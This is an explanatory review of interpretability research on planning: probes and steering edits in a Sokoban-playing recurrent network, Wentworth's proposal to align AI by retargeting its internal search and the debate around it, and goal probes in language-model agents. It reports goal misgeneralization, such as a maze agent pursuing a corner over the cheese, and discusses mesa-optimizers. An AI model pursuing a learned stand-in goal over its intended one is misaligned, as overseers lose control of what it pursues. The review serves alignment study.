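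Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed a network for this kind of problem in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They wanted to know whether ordinary reinforcement learning could produce planning by itself, so they gave the network no planning algorithm and no explicit world model (a component built to predict how the environment responds to actions). The network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a stack of convolutional layers with memory. Each layer keeps a set of grids from one move to the next and updates them using the current picture, another layer's output and the grids' earlier contents.

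The network runs through the whole stack several times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The agents described here have three layers and three ticks, for nine layer updates per move. Each layer has 32 channels. Unlike in the maze network, the grids don't shrink, so each position in a channel corresponds to one square of the puzzle. The memory lets the agent carry an unfinished plan over to the next move.

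The agent's behavior was the first sign of planning. Researchers can hold the agent still at the start of a level while the network keeps running on the same picture. Six of these "thinking steps" raised one DRC agent's success rate from 76.6 to 81.3 percent on medium-difficulty levels and from 42.8 to 49.7 percent on hard levels. The agent also sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six thinking steps removed about 75 percent of the circling early in a level, so the circling seems to give the network more time to compute.

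Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on all the later studies described here, says in the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* that he was not studying language models because it seemed hard to probe for their goals. In Sokoban, the targets are visible squares, so it is fairly clear what a signal for them should look like. If the network plans routes to the targets, they must enter the planning process somewhere. An edit at that point might change the destination while the network still plans the route. The proposal discussed in the next section is based on this idea.

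### Reading the plan square by square

Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plan with linear probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the probes to predict two things about every square of the puzzle:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each answer can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the episode ended.

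Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. The researchers scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. In the second layer, the probes for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Probes given the 3×3 patch of the puzzle around the square, instead of the network's activations, scored only about 0.4. The network must therefore have brought information from other parts of the puzzle to that square.

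When the researchers drew the predicted box pushes as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over several ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

Specially designed levels tested whether the extra computation is used to extend these routes. The agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a nearby target, but doing so blocks the entrance to a corridor with another box and target at its far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. One would expect this if a path has to grow back along the corridor before the network can detect the conflict.

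In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a similar probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to a level in the standard training set takes 30 steps, so the network can represent the whole solution to a typical level. The represented plan also became longer and more accurate during thinking steps.

### Forcing the long way round

To test whether the plan affects the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues used the probes' learned weights as steering vectors. If g is the list of 32 stored activations at one square, and w is the probe's weight vector for a particular answer, the edit is

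g′ = g + w

Adding the vector for "never" at a square pushes the network towards representing that square as one the agent won't use. Adding the vector for "left" pushes it towards a plan that uses the square in that direction.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally uses the short one. In half the levels the routes were for the agent, and in the other half they were for a box. The edit added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent used the long route and solved the level. As a control, the researchers repeated the edit with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length.

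| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors worked better than the random ones at every layer, but the random vectors did surprisingly well in the agent levels. Their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five random probes at layer 3, so at least one of them must have worked often. Random vectors may have succeeded because each level offers only two routes. Any vector that happens to make the short route less attractive will send the agent along the long one. The result for boxes at layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

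The researchers made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so the levels are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

Leaving out the "never" edits lowered the success rate much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Bush and colleagues infer that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares, and relies less on avoidance when planning a box's route. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones produced off-distribution activations and worked less well.

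The researchers also tried to improve the agent's plan. In 200 blocked-corridor levels, the unedited agent always made the fatal push unless it was given thinking steps. One edit added to the plan the direction in which the agent would later step into the corridor. At layer 2, this edit was highly successful, and the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. The edit contained no information about what to do with the box at the entrance. The network had to infer from the planned step that the box should go elsewhere, so it seems to have adjusted the rest of its plan to fit the edit.

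### Edits on ordinary levels

Handmade levels with two clear routes are an easy setting for this kind of test. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited plans in the hard levels of a standard collection and needed a more precise method. If h is the list of activations and p is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction, they used

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p)

This adds just enough of p to h to raise the probe's reading to a chosen value α. For example, if p is (1, 0), h is (3, 2) and α is 30, the result is (30, 2). The researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

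The edit sent the box in the intended direction in 49.3 percent of cases. Many of the failures involved moves that would have trapped the box, for example by pushing it against a wall it would later have to leave. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions in each case, and counted a success if at least one worked without obviously trapping the box. By this measure, the edit worked in 82.5 percent of cases.

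The researchers edited only the activations at the square where the box was standing, so those at other squares still represented the old plan. They suggest that this contradiction may explain some of the failures. The failures are therefore not clear evidence that the network rejects changes that would stop it from finishing the level.

### How a path grows and dies back

The probes show what the plan is, but not how the network makes it. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), which appeared in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined all 96 channels of a DRC network by hand. They could read the plan directly from individual channels.

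| Type of channel | Number | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabeled | 21 | unclear |

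The researchers call the first three types path channels. A path channel is active at squares that the box or the agent has yet to reach, whereas the direction channels in the maze network were active only around the mouse. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover the moves after that. The network can therefore plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second box's move until the first box has passed.

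Paths grow through the network's kernels, the windows of weights in its convolutional layers. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20×20 level:

1. Kernels that read the picture started short pieces of path at the box and the target.
2. Other kernels extended these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
3. The path from the target came to a junction where it could go straight on or turn. The kernels that extend a path in a straight line have larger weights than those that make it turn, so the straight branch won.
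4. This branch hit a wall, turned, and then ran into another wall.
5. The network produced strongly negative activations at the second wall. The kernels that extend paths also spread these negative values back along the branch, which weakened it as far as the junction.
6. The other branch could now grow. It met the path coming from the box, and together they formed a complete route.

To check that the negative values caused the retreat, the researchers made them positive at the second wall. The dead end no longer faded, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then tried the same edit in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones. They think the short-term result is lower because negative values also have other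 uses there, such as helping the network choose between routes.

The network chooses between routes through kernels that connect channels for different directions. If a box could go either down or right, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one at the box's square. When the researchers set these connections to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had similar path channels and kernels. This is reassuring because it was unclear in Heist how much of the mechanism would survive retraining.

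### What the network prefers

The network sometimes chooses a longer route over a shorter one, even though the reward penalizes every step. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory at the start of a level. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and both were two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, it chose the short one.

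The researchers conclude that the network picks whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest because paths grow at a limited speed. The tendency to pick short routes is therefore a side effect of how the network builds paths. The network doesn't seem to store an estimate of length that someone could edit to make the agent take long routes instead.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They had seen it revise its plans but could not find a value that it assigned to each plan. The 2025 paper, by many of the same researchers, argues that the activations in the path channels serve as this value because they determine which route the network keeps. It describes the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimization.

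The later paper has much better evidence about the mechanism, and it shows competing routes in the network at the same time. But its experiment with the two unfinished routes shows that the activations don't measure how much reward a route will bring, so whether they count as a value depends on how strictly one defines the term. The network builds its paths backwards from the targets, which is the more useful finding for redirecting the agent. The goal enters the plan as the set of points from which the network builds those paths, and the researchers did not find a separate score for good outcomes.

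### Erasing, changing and extending plans

To find out which channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the information that channels had accumulated over time. At a given step, they replaced the activations of a group of channels with those the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. This preserved anything the network could work out in a single step and removed anything that took longer.

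Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the agent's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Because the first group is larger, the researchers also did it to random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent. These results indicate that the network depends on plans stored in the path channels.

The other channels may still be important despite the 10.5 percent figure. They include the entity channels, which mainly mark targets. The targets are visible in every picture, so the network can find them again in a single step, and this test would leave most of that information in place.

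The researchers then edited activations to change the agent's next move, using 10,000 moments from ordinary play. They counted an edit as a success if the agent took any one of the alternative moves, as in the more generous of the two 2024 measures. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3 percent of cases, a small improvement on the probe's 82.5 percent by that measure. The success rate for a single move chosen in advance would presumably be lower.

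Edits to the agent-movement channels worked in only 53.2 percent of cases, partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits to the next-action channels worked in about 99 percent of cases, but those channels come just before the network's output, so editing them overrides the agent's move without showing much about its plan.

Understanding the kernels also allowed the researchers to get the network to solve a larger level. The network was trained on 10×10 grids, including the outer walls, and in much larger levels its paths faded before they connected. To run it on larger grids, the researchers had to replace its final layers with a small probe that reads off the next move. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2 kept the paths strong enough for it to solve a 40×40 version of the level described above. With a factor of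 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer back out of wrong paths. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, but the appendix that describes the experiment gives 1.2. Unlike the activation edits, this intervention changed the network's weights, and it made the network better at reaching the targets it already had.

### The aim survives a change of plan

All of these edits changed how the agent approached the puzzle but not its goal. In the experiments with two routes, an edit counted as a success only if the agent finished the level, so every success ended with all the boxes on targets.

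The agent's behaviour after the editing stops is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers defined success. In the 2024 study, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped pushing the agent towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Bush and colleagues saw something similar without editing any activations. When they added a wall across a planned route during a level, the network found another way to a target. When they removed a wall to open up a shorter route, the network sometimes switched and sometimes kept its old plan. In each case the targets stayed where they were, and the network kept building paths to them.

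One experiment came closer to changing a target. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next target and used it for the same kind of edit as before. The edit worked in 4.6 percent of cases on average, and in 13.2 percent by the more generous measure. The probe was poor, with an F1 score of 0.54 against 0.86 for the box-direction probe, so the low success rate doesn't rule out an editable signal for the next target. The network may represent the next target in a form that this probe missed, or it may not represent the target separately from the path to it.

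Even a successful edit of this kind would have made only a modest change. All four targets need a box in the end, so an agent that fills a different one first is still solving the same puzzle. A stronger redirection would have to make the agent push a box to a square that isn't a target.

### Could someone move a target?

The eight entity channels are the obvious place to try, and they mostly reflect what is visible in the picture. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the positions of visible things alone. The predictions' average correlation with the real activations was 0.71 for the entity channels and only 0.21 for the box-movement channels. At least one entity channel also affects what the agent does. According to an informal note in the paper, switching it off changed the agent's behavior in 18 of 20 levels. That channel responds to boxes and the agent's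 future positions as well as to targets, so the effect may not come from the targets.

None of these Sokoban studies reports trying to move a target by editing the entity channels. The research objective stated in Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, includes being able to tell what a network's "true goal" is, but the listed results concern the plan and how the network builds it.

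The experiment would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could choose an empty floor square, set the entity channels there to the values they normally have at a target, and remove those values from one of the real targets. They would repeat the edit at every tick and watch the path channels. If the edit worked, a path would grow backwards from the false target, and the agent would push a box there. The edit would have to account for channels that are displaced by a square or two and channels that mark targets with negative values.

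It might well fail because, as the 2025 study shows, the network feeds the picture into every layer at every tick, and the kernels that start paths at targets read the picture directly. The real target could therefore keep producing paths even if the entity channels no longer marked it. Researchers would then also have to edit the signals from the picture to the path channels. If editing only the entity channels failed, that would show that planning gets its targets from more than one source, not that the network cannot be redirected.

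A success would be more impressive than the maze result if the false target required a new and complicated route. In the maze, a false cheese signal might just strengthen pushes in one direction or another. In Sokoban, the agent would have to walk around to the correct side of a box and push it through a series of turns without trapping it. Doing this in many unfamiliar levels would be good evidence that the network's planning works for whatever square the edit marks. Painting a target on the same square in the picture would show, for comparison, how often the agent can reach that square when every part of the network receives the same information.

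But the agent would still have the standing goal of pushing boxes onto what its network represents as targets. Only the target location would have changed. To change the standing goal, researchers would need to change the kind of thing that backward paths start from. For example, they might change the kernels so that paths grow from squares beside a wall instead of from targets. They could then put the agent in new levels, without marking any squares for it, and see whether it finds squares beside a wall and pushes the boxes there.

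## The proposal to retarget an AI's internal search

If an agent's planner works toward whatever target it is given, changing that one input should redirect all of the agent's planning ability. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed controlling AI systems far more capable than a Sokoban player this way. He credits someone he calls Evan with observing that people with complicated schemes for aligning AI (getting it to pursue what we want) often say their schemes would work better with great interpretability tools. Wentworth argued that with tools that good, we could skip the schemes and set the AI's goal directly.

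His strategy, "Just Retarget the Search", has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of what we want it to pursue, such as human values or what the user intends.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for plans that achieve the concept from step 1.

The last step resembles giving a goal-conditioned policy a different g, except that nobody designed the input.

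Alignment researchers often distinguish choosing the right goal (outer alignment) from making sure the trained system pursues it rather than a stand-in (inner alignment). The mouse that walks past the cheese to the corner is a small failure of inner alignment. Wentworth thinks retargeting would eliminate the inner problem and leave only the outer one.

The strategy rests on two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds trained in the same environment form much the same concepts. If so, the AI will have a usable concept of what we want. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process whose target we can change.

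### Why training might produce a search

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), published five days after the proposal, Wentworth explained that by "search" he meant any process that accepts a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan for the one it receives. Many readers had taken the word to mean generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a gap in their calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, without imagining hundreds of complete trips.

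He expects training to favor such a process partly because it is compact. If a policy needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value, so many settings of the weights produce that policy and training is more likely to find one of them. In a varied environment, one general procedure for solving problems needs fewer parameters than a separate solution to each. A planner also benefits from being able to call itself on subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so its search must accept different destinations.

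Ivan Vendrov disputed the compactness argument in the comments on *What's General-Purpose Search*. He thought training favors small weights rather than short descriptions. If most parameters were free to vary, he argued, a language model like GPT-3 should be compressible by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance dropped sharply beyond a factor of about 2. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be roughly equivalent, and that a network with half its directions free would already fit Wentworth's argument. Vendrov still ended up thinking search was more likely than he had before, because general methods exist for making it efficient. He thought the argument from self-calling applied only to recurrent networks, which can reuse the same computation many times. The Sokoban network is recurrent and the maze network is not, which fits his view, but two networks trained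 on different games provide little evidence for it.

Thane Ruthenis added that agents often face situations where no memorized response works, which puts direct pressure on them to solve problems in general. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this.

### Changing the target but not the heuristic

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that retargeting was an interesting baseline, but he doubted that the systems we care about would contain a retargetable search. He thought this was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that the arguments for it were weak. He also objected that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with the plans. For example, if all ten routes a mouse considers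 lead to the corner, choosing the one that ends nearest the cheese won't help much.

Wentworth replied that search can be much more efficient than guessing and checking, and gave the example of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Shah answered that A* makes retargeting harder, because you would have to change its heuristic as well as its goal.

A* keeps a list of places it could examine next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

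steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining

This estimate is called the heuristic. Suppose an agent stands at square 0 of a long corridor and its target has always been square 3, so its heuristic is the distance to square 3. Someone now changes the target to square −3. The table compares the totals under the old heuristic with those under a new one that measures the distance to square −3.

| Square | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
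|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total, old heuristic | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Total, new heuristic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

With the new heuristic, A* examines squares 0, −1 and −2 and then reaches the target at −3. With the old one, it starts with 0, 1, 2 and 3 and examines at least eight squares before reaching −3. Having no heuristic would be better than using the old one, since A* would then work outwards evenly and could reach the target after examining five squares.

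The search with the old heuristic eventually finds the new target, but a network has limited time before it must act. If this agent can examine only four squares and then heads for the one it estimates to be closest to its target, it walks to square 3, the old target, even though its target has changed. In problems with several choices at every step, the number of positions searched unnecessarily can grow much faster than in a corridor.

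Wentworth answers that a search can generate its own heuristics by relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints. For example, a search that ignores the walls of a maze can estimate the distance to any target as a straight line, and recompute it when the target changes. The problem in the corridor came from a heuristic that stored "distance to square 3" instead of computing "distance to the target". He also thinks heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, starting with the calendar helps a busy person plan either a workout or a holiday.

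Shah then asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind. If the whole system is one big search with a single permanent goal, training would favor heuristics that work only for that goal. If the search is a component that the rest of the system calls with one subproblem after another, it has to accept many goals, but whatever chooses the subproblems makes the important decisions. Wentworth meant roughly the second design. He would retarget only the "outermost call", which sets the overall problem, and let the search keep choosing its own subproblems. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. He still expected real systems to be more specialized, with search playing a minor role.

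Another commenter objected that the best optimizers are specialized. The chess engine Stockfish combines search with heuristics for judging which positions are likely to win. If you wanted it to maximize the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would be useless, and so would its tables of solved endgames. The commenter expected a retargeted AI to lose to unmodified competitors because its specialized abilities would no longer help it. Others replied that an AI has to be fairly general to be very dangerous, and that an AI pursuing human values inefficiently might be good enough if competition is mild.

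### Could someone retarget a person?

Shah also asked whether we could retarget an adult human if we understood the brain and could edit it, and he expected that we couldn't. Wentworth said basically yes, although the result would be quite different from a normal human. He argued that people must have a search that accepts different goals, because they can plan for almost any goal someone gives them. As an example, he cited a colleague who had built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad by Christmas. He added that most people spend little time using this search and mostly act "out of cache", repeating solutions they already have.

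But the colleague presumably did these jobs for his own reasons, such as wanting to do his work well. The examples show that a person's targets are easy to change, but they are weak evidence about standing goals.

A commenter on Wentworth's later post *The Plan* (2025) made a similar point. The commenter thought that with perhaps a century of research, we might learn to edit someone so that they work on a chosen math problem for ten minutes. Making them work on it for 50 years on a desert island would be much harder, because they would eventually ask themselves why they were doing it. An edit that stopped them from asking would probably also damage their ability to solve the problem, since choosing good questions is a large part of mathematics.

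Another commenter was more optimistic because people can ask themselves what they would do if they had different goals, and come up with plans not much worse than their real ones. An edit might start that kind of reasoning and keep it going. The skeptical commenter later became somewhat more hopeful about well-defined research problems, especially if someone could repeat the edits over the years. Mini and colleagues also used repeated edits to keep their mouse on course.

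### Partial tools and imperfect concepts

Shah's other main reason for preferring the complicated schemes was that they benefit even from weak interpretability tools. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Even if the tools show only whether particular neurons are active, one AI could use them to point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because it requires finding both the right concept and the search. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on this point and on whether retargetable search exists.

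The maze experiments suggest that the contrast is somewhat less sharp. Mini and colleagues understood only a few channels and still gained partial control of the mouse. But when their edit failed, the mouse usually went to the top right, where it tended to go anyway. Partial control would be much less reassuring in a powerful system that kept returning to its old goal.

Even with perfect tools, we would still have to decide which target to write in. Wentworth says this makes the method too fragile for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He would prefer one that fails gracefully, and guesses that "user intention" is easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values".

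How easy retargeting is depends on which concepts the AI has. *Alignment Targets and The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an AI that has concepts for "feathers" and "bipedal" but not for "humans". We could try to specify humans as featherless bipeds, but a plucked chicken is one too, so we would have to add an exception for chickens, and probably many more. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that an AI may have only fuzzy versions of the concepts we need, because systems learn about things only as precisely as their training requires. Another commenter on *The Plan* doubted that an AI would naturally form concepts like love and humor, which may depend on how human minds work.

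### How would anyone recognize the search?

Rubi Hudson's *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) describes a separate difficulty with the second step of the proposal. Trying to cover every kind of search, Hudson defined it roughly as a process that starts with some options, repeatedly turns them into new sets, and ends by choosing an action. The options may be actions, outcomes or points in between. Hudson calls this definition useless because it is too broad to help anyone identify search in a network. Even a thermostat could count as searching over "up" and "down". A narrower definition, however, might miss the search that a network performs.

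Hudson also points out that many searches have no consistent overall objective. Finding such a search wouldn't reveal the system's goal or provide a place to write a new one. Hudson suggests looking for smaller steps, such as generating, comparing and eliminating options, but doubts the whole line of research is worth pursuing.

The Sokoban network illustrates both points. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it extends paths, weakens those that lead to dead ends, and chooses between routes, which are steps like those Hudson lists. They did not find a separate score for good outcomes. Someone looking for an explicit objective to replace might have overlooked the signals from which the network extends its paths, and concluded that it couldn't be retargeted.

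Wentworth has kept the proposal but now thinks most of the difficulty lies in identifying the concepts. In *The Plan* (2023), he argues that researchers have to discover the units in which a network represents things, rather than assume they are neurons or directions in a layer. The Heist network's shared channels show how a natural-looking choice of unit can mislead. Discovering the units requires a theory of which concepts arise naturally and how networks represent them. He thinks such a theory would remove the main obstacle to retargeting if general-purpose search is common in trained systems, and would make interpretability much more powerful even if it isn't. In the 2025 update, retargeting is still the last step of the plan, but he is working on the theory, and he describes the next advance as wide open.

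### What the small networks support

The maze and Sokoban networks both contain usable signals for the things they pursue. This only weakly supports the assumption about concepts, because cheese and targets are visible objects whose positions the network needs all the time. A system has no comparable need to form a precise concept of what its user intends. Concepts can be crude when training does not require precision. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents that recognized their goal object by a single color component. Using that concept as the target of a search would send the agent to anything with the right amount of that color.

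As for the assumption about search, the maze network could be partly retargeted even though nobody has demonstrated a search in it. But control was much weaker far from the path to the top right. The mouse behaved a little like the agent in the corridor, with a new target but machinery that still favored the old one. This is only a resemblance, since the maze network may have no heuristic in the A* sense.

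The Sokoban network fits Wentworth's picture better. It backs out of dead ends and settles on the route that connects first, and neither method depends on where the targets are, so both should still work if a target moved. Wentworth expects heuristics like these, which are specific to the environment but not to the goal. However, the network's planning handles only one type of problem, so it isn't general-purpose by his definition. There is also still no direct test that changes a target's location in the network's internal representation.

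Training may explain the difference between the two networks. Sokoban's targets change position from level to level, so training rewarded a planner that could work towards almost any square. The maze network's cheese was always in the same small region during training. Perhaps a network's target is easy to change only in the ways it changed during training. If so, the channel edit should steer the mouse to remote squares more easily in network 15, which trained with cheese placed across a large part of the grid, than in network 5.

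A capable AI trained on thousands of tasks would have had far more varied targets than either network, which favors Wentworth's proposal. But he most wants to replace the goal in the outermost call, which may be the only target that stayed the same throughout training.

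## Finding and changing targets in language models

Large language models are the closest thing today to an AI trained on thousands of tasks. They are networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers can use one as an agent by describing a situation in writing, letting the model write an action, carrying out that action and describing the result.

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from the text it is given. The mouse's tendency to seek cheese came from training, but the language-model agent heads for the square marked G because its instructions tell it to, and anyone who can change the instructions can redirect it. Editing activations is still useful for testing whether a signal that looks like a goal affects what the model does, and it might also change motives that came from training and appear nowhere in the instructions.

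These networks are also harder to search. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of activations for each one. Every layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Each layer can also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention. No channel lines up with a picture of the maze. The goal's location might be in the activations at the goal square's token, at the end of the instructions, or both, and in many layers at once.

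### An agent on a written grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave it text grids with one token per square, using A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a single move, and the researchers updated the grid and asked for the next move.

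The agent does worse on harder grids. The share of its moves that lie on a shortest path falls from 97.3 percent on 7×7 grids to 78.7 percent on 15×15 grids, and from 100 percent on open grids to 66.6 percent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. If the starts and goals are in random places, this result doesn't rule out a pull like the mouse's towards the top right, because such a pull would help on some grids and hurt on others, and reflecting them all would leave the average unchanged.

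When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The Heist agent also fetched keys it didn't need, but its training had always rewarded it for doing so. For the language model, the researchers suspect an association learned from the training text, where keys usually mean progress in a game.

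### Reading a map from the activations

To find out what the model represents about the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the last three tokens before it starts reasoning. They trained a probe that takes these activations and a square's coordinates (x, y) and predicts whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Running the probe on every square produces a map.

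A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units labeled about 70 percent of squares correctly across grid sizes, with a high of 75.7 percent on 11×11 grids. It recognized the true goal square 83 to 99 percent of the time but also tended to label neighboring squares as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on the largest grids. The probe identified walls less clearly. Its map of the grid was most accurate when decoded from a middle layer, though the goal could already be read from an early one.

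A linear probe reached only 39.1 percent on the 11×11 grids, and the researchers conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. This would matter for editing, because a steering vector is a linear edit and works best when a property corresponds to a direction. But the probe's design may be to blame. For each possible label, a linear probe of this kind computes

score = w · h + ax + by + c

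where h is the list of activations and the other letters are fixed after training. A change in h raises or lowers the score for "goal" by the same amount at every square, so the probe is badly equipped to follow a goal that moves from one grid to the next, however the model stores it. Linear probes for the goal's row and column would be a fairer test.

The nonlinear probe's accuracy drops from 75 to 60 percent after the model has written its reasoning. The researchers suggest that the activations have shifted from describing the grid to choosing the next move. The model also doesn't need to keep a map of the grid in its activations, since attention gives it access to the original grid.

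### Do the moves fit the map?

An agent with a wrong map can make wrong moves while still pursuing its goal. The researchers therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that the decoded map would make right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
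| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5 percent of moves fit the decoded map, and 57.9 percent of the wrong moves would have been right if the map were accurate. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors come from an imprecise map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

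The evidence is weaker than it looks because the decoded map predicts the agent's moves less well than the true grid, which about 87 percent of the moves fit. An incorrect map can also match a move by chance. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so even a map decoded from another grid would often agree with the agent. Comparing the agent's moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the 57.9 percent agreement is coincidence. The researchers got a better fit by allowing several candidate squares for the agent and the goal, but more candidates also make it easier for any move to count as a fit.

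They also looked for plans, using a decoder that predicts the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right in 41.5 percent of cases from activations recorded before the reasoning, and in 66.5 percent from those recorded after it. Its best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3 percent, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1 percent of the time, though a guesser who knew that agents tend to keep going in one direction would do better. This is weak evidence of planning compared with the Sokoban network, whose moves a probe could predict dozens of steps ahead.

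### Copying activations from another grid

The probe results don't show that the model uses the information the probes decode. To test that, the researchers used pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal on both. They copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other and checked whether the model's move changed. They tried this with four sets of tokens: all the grid's tokens, only those for the squares that differed, those just before the reasoning, and those just after it.

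Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts across three layers. Copying all layers at once changed it every time, at least at the grid's tokens and at the token just before the answer. In 144 control runs, where both grids called for the same move, the move did not change.

Replacing activations in every layer succeeds at both positions, but neither edit isolates a signal for the goal. Later tokens can get information about the grid by attending to the grid's tokens, so replacing the activations at those tokens in every layer is nearly the same as putting a different grid in the prompt. At the token before the answer, replacing every layer copies over a decision the model has already computed.

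Editing a single layer can fail because the rest of the network still has the original grid. Other tokens read the grid in earlier layers and may read it again elsewhere. If the model's written reasoning stays in the prompt, it may also name the move. The researchers conclude that the information is spread over layers. They tested only three layers, one at a time, so editing several neighboring layers together might still work.

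### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers at Anthropic had more success with a different kind of target in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet and studied how it wrote the second. To do this, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for part of the network. Much like a sparse autoencoder, it expresses the model's computation in terms of features, which often have a recognizable meaning.

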